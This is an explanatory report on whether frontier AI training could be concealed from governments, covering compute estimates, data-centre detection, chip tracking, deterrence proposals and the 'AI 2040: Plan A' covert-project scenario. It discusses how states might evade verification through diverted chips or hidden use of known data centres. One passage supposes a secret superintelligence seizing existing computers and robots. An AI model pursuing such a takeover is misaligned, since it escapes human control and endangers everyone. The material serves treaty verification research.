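# Whether Frontier-Scale AI Training Can Be Concealed from Governments

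## What a frontier training run needs and what hiding one would mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies train them by running one very large calculation for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Governments have begun to regulate this work, and researchers have drafted treaties that would limit it. Both kinds of rule need someone who can notice a breach, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that states are much more likely to agree on limits they can check. It therefore matters whether anyone could train a frontier model without a watching government finding out, and the answer depends first on what training physically requires.

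### How large a training run is

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training starts with useless parameters and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, so a run's size is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, called floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

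Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give two ways to estimate the total. One works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × duration × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is typically between 20% and 60%, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, is now the field's standard unit for counting computing power. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Frontier training runs usually last two to four months.

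A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation performs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, get about 6 × 10²⁶ for the same chips and duration, despite assuming a lower utilisation of 35%, because they assume an 8-bit format, which doubles the peak speed. An outsider who counted every chip correctly could therefore still misjudge the total compute by a factor of nearly two.

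The other method counts six operations per parameter for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data. Two are for running the model forwards on the token, and four are for calculating how to correct the model. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, this rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below a more detailed count. Only the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, so an outside observer has to estimate from the number of chips and how long they run.

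A developer can train a model with fewer chips by running them for longer, up to a point. The largest training run on public record, by the research group Epoch AI's count, is that of Grok 4, a model from the company now named SpaceXAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 100,000 H100s would need just under five months for a run of that size, and 10,000 would need about four years. Erben and colleagues report a common view that runs will probably never exceed a year. A year-long run would need about 40,000 H100s. A longer run can therefore shrink the site by a factor of two or three, but shrinking it further would take too long in a field that moves this fast.

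### From chips to megawatts

According to NVIDIA's datasheet, a server with eight H100 chips draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. For 100,000 chips, that comes to 127.5 megawatts (MW), which is the basis for the figure of about 130 MW in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The chip accounts for only 700 of the 1,275 watts. The other 575 or so go to ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies in the same server.

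A working cluster also needs storage and switches between the servers, which bring Patel and Nishball's estimate to roughly 150 MW. This is the IT power, the load of the computing equipment alone. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses typically add another 20% to 50%, so the whole site might draw 180 to 225 MW at full load. El Capitan, the largest supercomputer at an American national laboratory when Patel and Nishball wrote, needed about 30 MW of IT power.

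The ratio of chips to megawatts changes with each generation of hardware. For a more recent Nvidia system, the GB200, Epoch AI calculates that a site needs 2.44 watts for every watt its chips use. It multiplies chip power by 1.53 to get server power, by 1.14 to include all other IT equipment, and by 1.4 to include the rest of the facility. Each newer chip draws more power than an H100 but does far more arithmetic per watt. To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100.

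### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and engineering estimates to maintain a public database of AI data centres. The five largest by computing capacity are listed below, with their users according to a June 2026 Epoch AI analysis.

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
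| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has nearly fifteen times the computing capacity that trained Grok 4. It draws about 0.84 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.275 kilowatts for an actual H100 in its server. New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's own chips, draws about 1.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The same amount of computing can therefore need noticeably less power at one site than at another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rough figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which puts a site with 10,000 of them at 10 MW.

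The database covers 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that it covered 44% of the world's AI computing in September 2026, when it listed 86 sites. The rest is not necessarily secret just because one research group hasn't mapped it yet. One Chinese site that the group has studied, Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is about what Grok 4 needed.

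Such data centers need money, land and people as well as power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that building and equipping Stargate Abilene requires $32 billion, a few thousand construction workers and about two years. SpaceXAI reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days, so two years is not the minimum.

### What the chips do all day

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of data, mostly text, which teaches it language, facts and some ability to reason. The chips must constantly share their corrections to the parameters, so developers have generally put them close together and connected them with fast links.

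In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. Producing the attempts uses much of the computing, and adjusting the model uses relatively little.

Inference means running a model to produce output without changing the model, as when a customer asks a chatbot a question. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that inference appears to be a growing share of AI computing, though the forecasts it cites differ on how far the shift will go.

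These categories overlap. The attempts in RL are a kind of inference, and developers also use finished models to write training data for new ones. Erben and colleagues warn that pretraining is no longer one distinct, dominant phase. Most of a company's computing also goes to work other than the runs that produce its products. OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments. A large training run therefore has plenty of similar-looking work around it.

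### Five things one might hide

The most obvious thing to conceal is the building, or at least the fact that it is a data centre. The next is the chips, which leave records as they pass from factory to packager to buyer, even if nobody has seen the building where they end up.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, so even an accurate register of owners would not show who trains which models. Epoch AI's June analysis lists no user for DayOne Nusajaya, a Malaysian site with about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

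Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists that site's power (237 MW), capacity (199,000 H100-equivalents), cost and chip types, but still marks the user as "speculative". It is even harder for outsiders to tell whether the chips are training a model or answering questions.

The finished model is only a file. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk drive, although Meta used 16,384 H100s to train it. A company could train a model without hiding the training run and still keep the model, or its abilities, secret.

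Most of the disagreement about concealment concerns two cases, hidden facilities and hidden use. A hidden facility is a data centre whose existence or nature the watching government does not know. Hidden use is training that the government does not know about, in a data centre that it does know about. The literature on treaties makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. Wasil and colleagues write of unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs, while Koopmanschap and Barten separate detecting hidden capacity from keeping monitored sites within the rules.

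A satellite image of cooling equipment can help reveal a hidden facility, but it shows almost nothing about hidden use of a known one. Whoever builds a hidden facility has to conceal all of its power capacity, while hidden use requires only that a fraction of a known fleet go unexplained. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 100,000 used to train Grok 4 would be about 6% of that.

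### Hidden by whom, and from whom

A domestic regulator can demand documents, question staff and impose fines, but it may have little capacity to look for undeclared activity. A foreign intelligence service has none of those legal powers. It relies on methods a state can use without the other side's consent, especially satellites. Wasil and colleagues call these methods "national technical means", a term borrowed from arms control.

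Treaty inspectors enter facilities by agreement. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors at a Soviet missile plant watched every truck that left the gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

The public is the weakest of these watchers, but it is useful to study because it publishes its methods. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes Epoch AI's staff searching satellite images, building permits and local legal documents. A government can find anything they can, and presumably much more.

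The party hiding a training run could be a firm, a state, or a firm backed by a state. A firm acting alone has to buy electricity from a utility, apply for permits and answer to courts. A state can classify the permits, instruct the utility and close the airspace. A firm with state backing gets much of this protection, but only against foreigners, since its own government knows about the run. Scher and Thiergart design their checks against well-resourced states, the hardest opponent. A result about a firm evading its home regulator may not apply to a state, or vice versa, because a state does not need to hide from its own agencies.

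Whether training can be hidden depends on who is hiding it, how large the run is, who is watching, and how long it must stay secret. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Discovery after that point may come too late to be useful. A new secret facility has to stay hidden through both construction and the run, which at Abilene's pace means more than two years. Secret use of an existing building has to stay hidden only during the run, perhaps three months.

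Size is the hardest of these terms to define, because what counts as "frontier scale" keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The largest single site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled roughly every seven months since. Patel and Nishball estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on some 20,000 chips of an older type. By the formula above, 10,000 H100s drawing 13 MW could repeat that training in about two months.

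"Frontier" can also mean a fixed level of ability, and the computing needed to reach that level falls as methods improve. Legal thresholds, such as the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP, stay the same unless someone revises them. How much computing a state must hide depends on which meaning is used. Suppose a state begins a secret site today, sized to match the largest current run, and takes two years to build it. If the fivefold trend holds, the site would need to be twenty-five times larger to match the frontier when it opens. If the state wanted only a model as good as today's best, the original site would be more than enough.

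## The view that frontier-scale training cannot be hidden

Many researchers who write about AI treaties, and some who write about rivalry between states, believe that nobody could train a frontier model without other governments noticing. They point out that the largest runs need a huge number of chips, close together, in a building with an enormous power supply. The building, the electricity, the chips and the staff each leave a different kind of trace, and hiding one usually does little to hide the rest. Putting the building underground, for example, does not erase the chip maker's sales records or reduce the heat the chips give off. A secret project has to hide all of these traces until it finishes.

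### Computing power as the visible ingredient

Sastry, Heim and colleagues first stated this view in full in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They compared computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people to find which of these ingredients of AI a government could most easily regulate. They rated computing power as highly detectable, people as moderately detectable, and data and algorithms, along with finished models, as hard to detect. Data, algorithms and models are information, which people can copy and send at almost no cost, whereas computing power comes from machines that take up space and draw electricity.

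The AI supercomputers they described drew up to dozens of megawatts and filled buildings the size of several football fields. The owners had to go through a complicated process to get permits and power. Colossus 2 draws more than a gigawatt, so their argument is now stronger for the very largest sites.

There are also few places to search. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 MW in 2023, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 above 10 MW. Both numbers have presumably risen since, but an intelligence agency could still investigate a few hundred sites one at a time.

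Sastry and colleagues qualify their claim in several ways. They accept that someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though they expect this to raise the cost significantly, and they note that nobody has yet demonstrated an underground AI supercomputer. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a successfully hidden site would also be missing from the record. They also warn that most large data centres contain general-purpose computers, so finding a data centre does not show that it holds AI chips, and that spreading training across many sites could undermine detection.

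### How later authors use the claim

*Computing Power* was mostly about regulation, where the government can ask for documents. Later work on treaties extends the claim to states trying to deceive each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a classified government programme probably got its chips through traceable channels at some point. Sales records could therefore expose a site that satellites had missed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many other specialised components, so records from the suppliers of those components could also help expose a site.

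Both treaty proposals treat these as separate lines of evidence. This strengthens the argument, because a state with a good chance of defeating any one method may still have a poor chance of defeating all of them. That chance depends on whether the methods fail independently, and a government that controls its own utilities, builders and press might defeat several with one order.

The same literature makes substantial concessions about what could be hidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that data centres would be hard to find with some methods if they were underwater or otherwise hidden by an operator with strong security. Scher and Thiergart think a state might generate substantial power covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. That could be enough for 100,000 H100s, about what a run the size of Grok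 4's needs, but not for Colossus 2. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) uses the most categorical wording, writing that frontier-scale data centres "cannot be hidden" because they are too big and use too much power. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this as a premise and asks whether it protects the rules that depend on it. It does only if frontier training needs a frontier-scale data centre. If developers could spread the same work over many small sites, frontier-scale data centres would still be impossible to hide, but regulators would learn little about training from finding them.

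### Why deterrence needs visible projects

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes a form of deterrence that depends on states being able to see each other's AI projects. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The three expect that a state with sole control of it could dominate all others, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons. Rivals would therefore want to sabotage a project to build superintelligence before it succeeded, and the threat of sabotage should discourage states from starting one. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

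MAIM requires different information from nuclear deterrence. In nuclear deterrence, a state can tolerate its rival having warheads as long as it would detect them coming and could strike back, as Wildeford and Delaney explain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. MAIM relies on sabotage rather than retaliation, and the sabotage has to happen while the rival is still developing its AI, because afterwards the rival may be too powerful to stop. States therefore need to find the project early and know where to strike it. A state that was confident of keeping its project secret would have little reason to fear sabotage.

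Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), defending the proposal against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that a state cannot easily put them underground, out of reach of conventional attack. This is a claim about protecting a site, since a rival might know where a bunker is and still be unable to destroy it, but size and heat also make a site easier to find. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have remarkably lax security, which leaves their information open to well-resourced states.

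MAIM depends on that inside information because its main red line is an activity that a rival could carry out in a publicly known data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to deter "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems develop their own successors. They say that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond, and they suggest that inspections could make a recursion easier to detect.

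Jason Ross Arnold doubts that this would be enough. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a superintelligence project. They might also miss a better algorithm that needed no new buildings. Arnold's example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and built with much less infrastructure than American frontier developers used. R1 surprised senior American policymakers, although DeepSeek was a known company working on a known kind of model.

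Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead states to attack too early or by mistake, but reply that this danger exists in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt their proposal. This is a reasonable defence of their recommendations, which include talks and inspections as well as threats, but it does not show that rivals can already see enough for the threats to work as intended.

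### Whether rivals would notice a national project

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the same premise to argue against racing to superintelligence at all. Some Americans want their government to build it in a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, but point out that a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack the project before it finished.

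Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could avoid serious risk of such a conflict in only three situations. The first is that China does not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The second is that China thinks it could win, in which case the race would be too close for either side to slow down for safety. The third is that the United States keeps its progress secret, which they think is unlikely because China could monitor the project's energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers.

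Better security would not necessarily solve the problem. If Chinese spies got into the project, China could copy the research and keep up. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. But keeping spies out might lead China to decide that it had to attack.

They see the same visibility as good news for a treaty. Satellites could observe the construction of huge data centres without inspectors entering military sites, where they might learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Nor would verification have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with a game between two states. Each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. The average payoffs are then:

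holding back = 10*p*

racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With these payoffs, even quite unreliable monitoring could give a state enough confidence to comply. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to exceed 1/2. People who want to race presumably think this payoff is large. Katzke and Futerman answer that winning alone would probably bring war, loss of control over the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. Their case for accepting imperfect detection therefore depends on that judgment as well as on how visible data centres are.

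### The cost of secrecy

Even if a state could hide a frontier project, doing so might put the project too far behind its competitors to be worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting a project against theft and sabotage would take significant time and effort and make it much less competitive. Hiding a project has much the same effect, because a secret developer has to rule out many of the places where land and power are available soonest, and may have to build underground.

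A hidden project also has less choice of supplier. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today, because such factories have to be so large and complex. The project must therefore get its chips from the few existing producers, whose sales others can trace, or use worse chips.

Recruitment would be slower too. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says that a standard US government background check can take months or even years, and that a secret national AI project would need more intensive screening. For comparison, the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. A secret AI project would also have to check that its computer components were secure. Katzke and Futerman add that close surveillance and computers cut off from outside networks might put off the best researchers. Concentrating everything at one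 secure site would also make the project easier to destroy in a single attack.

Even a short delay matters when the computing used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year. Suppose a secret project planned to match the largest open run. If it finished six months late, it would have used only about 45% as much computing as the largest open run by then, and if it finished a year late, 20%.

The expense and delay of secrecy are a weaker safeguard under a strict treaty than in an open race. If a treaty had stopped frontier training everywhere else, a secret project could take several extra years and still come out ahead. However, each extra year would increase the chance that satellites, auditors or unhappy employees would expose it.

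### What the view does and does not claim

The most defensible version of this view is that a capable foreign government would discover any attempt to build and run one of the world's largest AI data centres, and learn the site's rough size, before the project achieved its aim. The claim does not cover every data centre that could train a useful model. It also assumes that frontier training will continue to need very large sites, which Katzke and Futerman acknowledge could change with distributed training or much better algorithms.

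Finding a site does not reveal what its chips are doing. Sastry and colleagues say that outsiders would need the owner to monitor and report how its computers are used, which raises privacy concerns. Wildeford and Delaney say that a rival might watch an AI project proceed openly and still be unable to judge how dangerous the resulting system was. They also describe a strategy, which would not require hiding any buildings, in which the United States would deliberately make its progress hard to assess and threaten massive retaliation against any sabotage.

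Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. That argument is harder to maintain in late 2026, when the largest known sites are all commercial. A government that discovered another site of that size would still have to work out whether it was a secret weapons project or an ordinary business.

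## The view that a state could hide a smaller project that still matters

A state that cheats on an AI treaty only has to get further than the states that comply. If the treaty stops or slows those states, a project much smaller than the world's largest data centre would have time to overtake them. People who hold this second view generally agree that nobody could hide a site like Colossus 2. They ask how much computing power a determined state could hide, and how dangerous that amount would be.

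A smaller project can still be very large by today's standards. In the most detailed study of the question, the hypothetical covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, these could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 29 days, and more than twelve times that much computation in a year.

### A scenario that includes cheating

The study is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit. In it, the United States and China make a deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its authors recommend the plan but don't predict it, and they put its chance of happening at 3% to 15%, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that America makes only good choices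 in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would, including by trying to cheat.

As Hamamoto describes it, the deal starts in 2029 with a count of the world's AI chips, while all new training stops. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for the chips of every company with more than about 2,800. They fail to trace about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners had retired the chips. Analysts later find half of that 1% in data centres they locate with satellites. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

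### How much could stay hidden

Alexander writes that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% unfound. The post applies this 1.5% first to all the chips in the world and then to China's alone. The AI Futures Project expects the world to have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that is 3 million. If China owned, say, a tenth of the total, 1.5% of its share would be only 300,000.

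The scenario's supplement on covert projects suggests the first meaning. It estimates that a competent Chinese effort could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% interval) if it began a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side of the plan well. The 1.5% therefore looks like the top of this range, rounded up, and the 500,000 in the story falls in the lower part.

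| Share | Share of what | Amount, out of 200 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | All existing chips | 3,000,000 |
| 1.5% | China's chips, if China owned a tenth of the total | 300,000 |
| About 1% | World computing, the most either side could be hiding after the first year | 2,000,000 |
| 0.1% to 1.4% | World computing that China could divert | 200,000 to 2,800,000 |
| 0.25% | World computing, the covert project in the story | 500,000 |

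The supplement's range covers what China could take without giving the United States *unambiguous* evidence of a violation, though American officials might have strong suspicions well before that point. The range also doesn't account for the chance that someone finds the project later. But the amounts are plausible, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

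### Why count chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, and Plan A takes the same approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also describes ways to locate existing chips.

A good reason to prefer counting chips over searching for facilities is that an unsuccessful search proves very little. Analysts who have looked at every large building in a province still don't know how much computing they missed. But if inspectors know how many chips the world's factories have made and have found all but 1% of them, they know that all hidden facilities combined contain at most that 1%, even if some are underground and others are small. Inspectors also have only a few factories to watch, whereas a hidden facility could be almost anywhere.

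Searching also works worst against operators with strong security, whose sites are likely to be hard to find, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Satellites and informants depend on the operator failing to hide something, whereas a chip count can draw on other companies' records.

Counting chips has weaknesses too. It fails if a state has a secret factory or if the old sales records are wrong. It works much better for future chips, which inspectors can follow from the factory, than for chips sold years before the treaty. A state that expected a treaty could set some chips aside early, which is why the cheating in the supplement starts a year before the treaty.

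### Why a covert project would be slow

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a state using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. A baffled reader of the scenario asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to make progress that the AI Futures Project expects to take one year without a deal. In that case, it expects AI to go from automating programming in early 2030 to superintelligence in early 2031. The reader calculated that the covert project would reach superintelligence in about 2044.

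The AI Futures Project answered that AI progress depends heavily on computing power. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research, so the covert project would have one two-hundredth as much computing power as the world's open researchers. A project with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, and once AI systems do much of the research, it also has fewer researchers.

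A simpler calculation than the detailed model shows how the result depends on the relationship between computing power and research speed. If research speed were proportional to computing power, the covert project would take 200 years to do one year's work. If it rose with the square root of computing power, the work would take about 14 years, which is close to the scenario's date. On the same square-root rule, a project at the top of the supplement's range, with 2.8 million H100-equivalents, would need six years, and one at the bottom would need 22. The conclusion that there would be more than a decade to spare therefore depends a lot on how much computing power the state managed to hide.

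Comparing the covert project with all the world's researchers also overstates the gap, because no single company would have all 100 million chips. A leading company with a quarter of them would have 50 times as many as the covert project, so the square-root rule would give about seven years.

Under Plan A, however, the covert project would fall further behind in computing power every year. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034. If the covert project still had 500,000, its share of the world's total would have fallen from 1/400 to 1/120,000. The open companies reach the level of top human experts in 2035 and then pause, so the covert project would spend years catching up before it could take the lead.

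The project would also have to stay hidden all that time. The team behind the scenario puts the chance that it would avoid detection and move fast enough at less than 10%, in a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project's blog. The team expects to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, thanks to lie detectors and ways of checking data centres without exposing private data. One member puts the chance that such lie detectors would exist in a world like Plan A's at only about two in three. The team is less sure that someone would find a project of this size without these tools, but still thinks it very likely.

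### Leaked methods and stolen models

Several readers thought the covert project would get more help than this allows. Plan A requires companies to publish almost all their AI research, so a secret team could learn about each new algorithm without running the experiments behind it. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is a problem and says that limiting such leaks is one of the main reasons the plan tries to make progress through more computing power instead of better algorithms. A secret team could use methods from published papers, but it would have no similar way to get a hundred million chips.

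That reply works only if governments can slow algorithmic progress. The team expects the publication rule to help, because companies have less reason to pay for discoveries that their rivals can use immediately. But researchers often like publishing, so the rule might attract them. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the scenario, found this objection compelling when a podcast host raised it, and agreed that the slowdown would have to come mostly from regulation. Another critic doubts that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. Officials would need months to notice that a published technique was important, and by then companies in several countries would be using it.

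A stolen finished model would help a covert project even more than papers would, because the project could run it without training its own. Plan A therefore keeps finished models secret. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres where guards search people for USB drives and connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The estimate of more than a decade assumes that this security holds.

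A large enough improvement in efficiency would make the chip count much less useful. One commenter expects researchers to find an algorithm that can produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict who can learn about new methods. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that it was open to stricter limits if there was political support and a way to reduce the harm to public debate. Another participant pointed out that even if publication were restricted, the American and Chinese governments would know the efficient method, and each could use it in secret.

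Astral Codex Ten argues that improving efficiency would eventually make any deal between countries that distrust each other unworkable. Once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. The countries would have to get what they wanted from the deal before then, within a few decades at most.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised a different objection, that China would gain from cheating even if its project failed, because the deal would slow America down. But China would get that benefit just by signing. Cheating would add a small chance of winning and a risk of being caught, and if the deal then collapsed, China would be back in a race it was losing.

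### If everyone else stops

Plan A lets the open companies continue developing AI, which makes a small covert project less dangerous. A stricter alternative, Plan S, would halt frontier development indefinitely. Some critics would go further and destroy the chip factories and many of the existing chips.

The AI Futures Project thinks a full halt might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make cheating more rewarding. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A. Under a full halt, it might spend the 2030s making its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while nobody else made progress. By 2040 it could be a few years from fully automating AI research, with superintelligence following a few years later. The team says it isn't obvious how this would turn out.

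The critic who proposed destroying the factories is less worried. He thinks there is a better than 70% chance that spies would discover the project, and that the other side would then very likely bomb it. He also believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project that ran for more than a decade would have to replace nearly all its chips, and with the factories destroyed, it would have nowhere to buy them. Under Plan A, new chips would still be made, but inspectors would track them from the factory.

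He adds that a secret superintelligence would have less to work with in a world without many computers or robots. It would have to build its own factories or drones, and other countries would probably notice. Under Plan A, it might be able to take over some of the enormous number of computers and robots that already existed. So a full halt would give a covert project a better chance of getting ahead, but could make it harder to turn a lead into power.

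### Common ground with the first view

The first two views differ over only a small part of the world's computing power. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, says that about 99% of that power is in large data centres that their owners could declare. He also argues that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

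Even the project in the scenario would be difficult to hide at one site. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 420 MW of IT power, more than forty times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten find satellites can reliably detect a site. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed by 2029, but the state would probably still have to disguise a very large building or divide the chips among many smaller ones. Either could slow the project further.

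The authors say that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, that substantial uncertainty remains, and that more research could improve the estimates considerably. Their figures also assume a working deal, with declarations and foreign inspectors. Without such a deal, a state could much more easily hide 500,000 H100-equivalents, but it would be competing against rivals who hadn't slowed down.

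## The view that the data centre is visible but the training inside it is not

A state that already has many AI chips in known data centres may not need a secret data centre, since it could train a secret model in the ones it has. People who hold this third view think hidden use is a more practical risk than a hidden facility, because it needs no construction, smuggled chips or new power supply.

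*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a cheat will usually choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch, so a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part. As inspectors get better at finding secret data centres, cheating inside known ones therefore becomes more attractive.

### A small share of a large fleet

The largest sites now have far more chips than the largest publicly known training run needed. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's run in about ten days using all its chips, or in just under five months using 7% of them while the rest did their usual work. A bigger run would be harder to hide this way. One five times the size of Grok 4's would occupy about a third of Colossus 2 for the same period.

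A large training run is harder to hide at a smaller site. A run of Grok 4's size would take up nearly all of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, and the site's usual customers would presumably notice. Hiding such a run at a single site is therefore mainly an option for owners of the very largest data centres, and the five largest in Epoch AI's database are all in the United States.

A data centre looks much the same from the outside whatever its chips are computing. Epoch AI can name three users of Colossus 2 but can't say what any of them is running. At some well-mapped sites, such as Google's in Omaha, it isn't even sure who the user is.

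Hiding a training run in a known data centre also has drawbacks. Chips used for the secret run can't serve customers or do acknowledged research, and the people who plan a company's computing would probably notice if 100,000 were unavailable. Rivals also know where to request an inspection and, in a crisis, where to strike. How much these drawbacks matter depends on whether a customer is hiding the run from its cloud provider, a company from its government, or a state from other states.

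### What a cloud provider can see

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can observe some of how they are used. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use cloud providers to help enforce AI rules, much as they use banks to help stop money laundering. A provider knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer reserved and for how long. Many providers also record energy use and the traffic between servers to maintain the equipment.

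Cloud providers don't normally see the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues think the information providers already collect is probably enough to tell large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much computing a job used. That information isn't enough to show what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

These records are much less useful if the provider doesn't know who the customer really is. The US government began work on identification rules for foreign cloud customers under a 2023 executive order, and Heim and colleagues wanted to extend them to domestic customers using frontier-scale computing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

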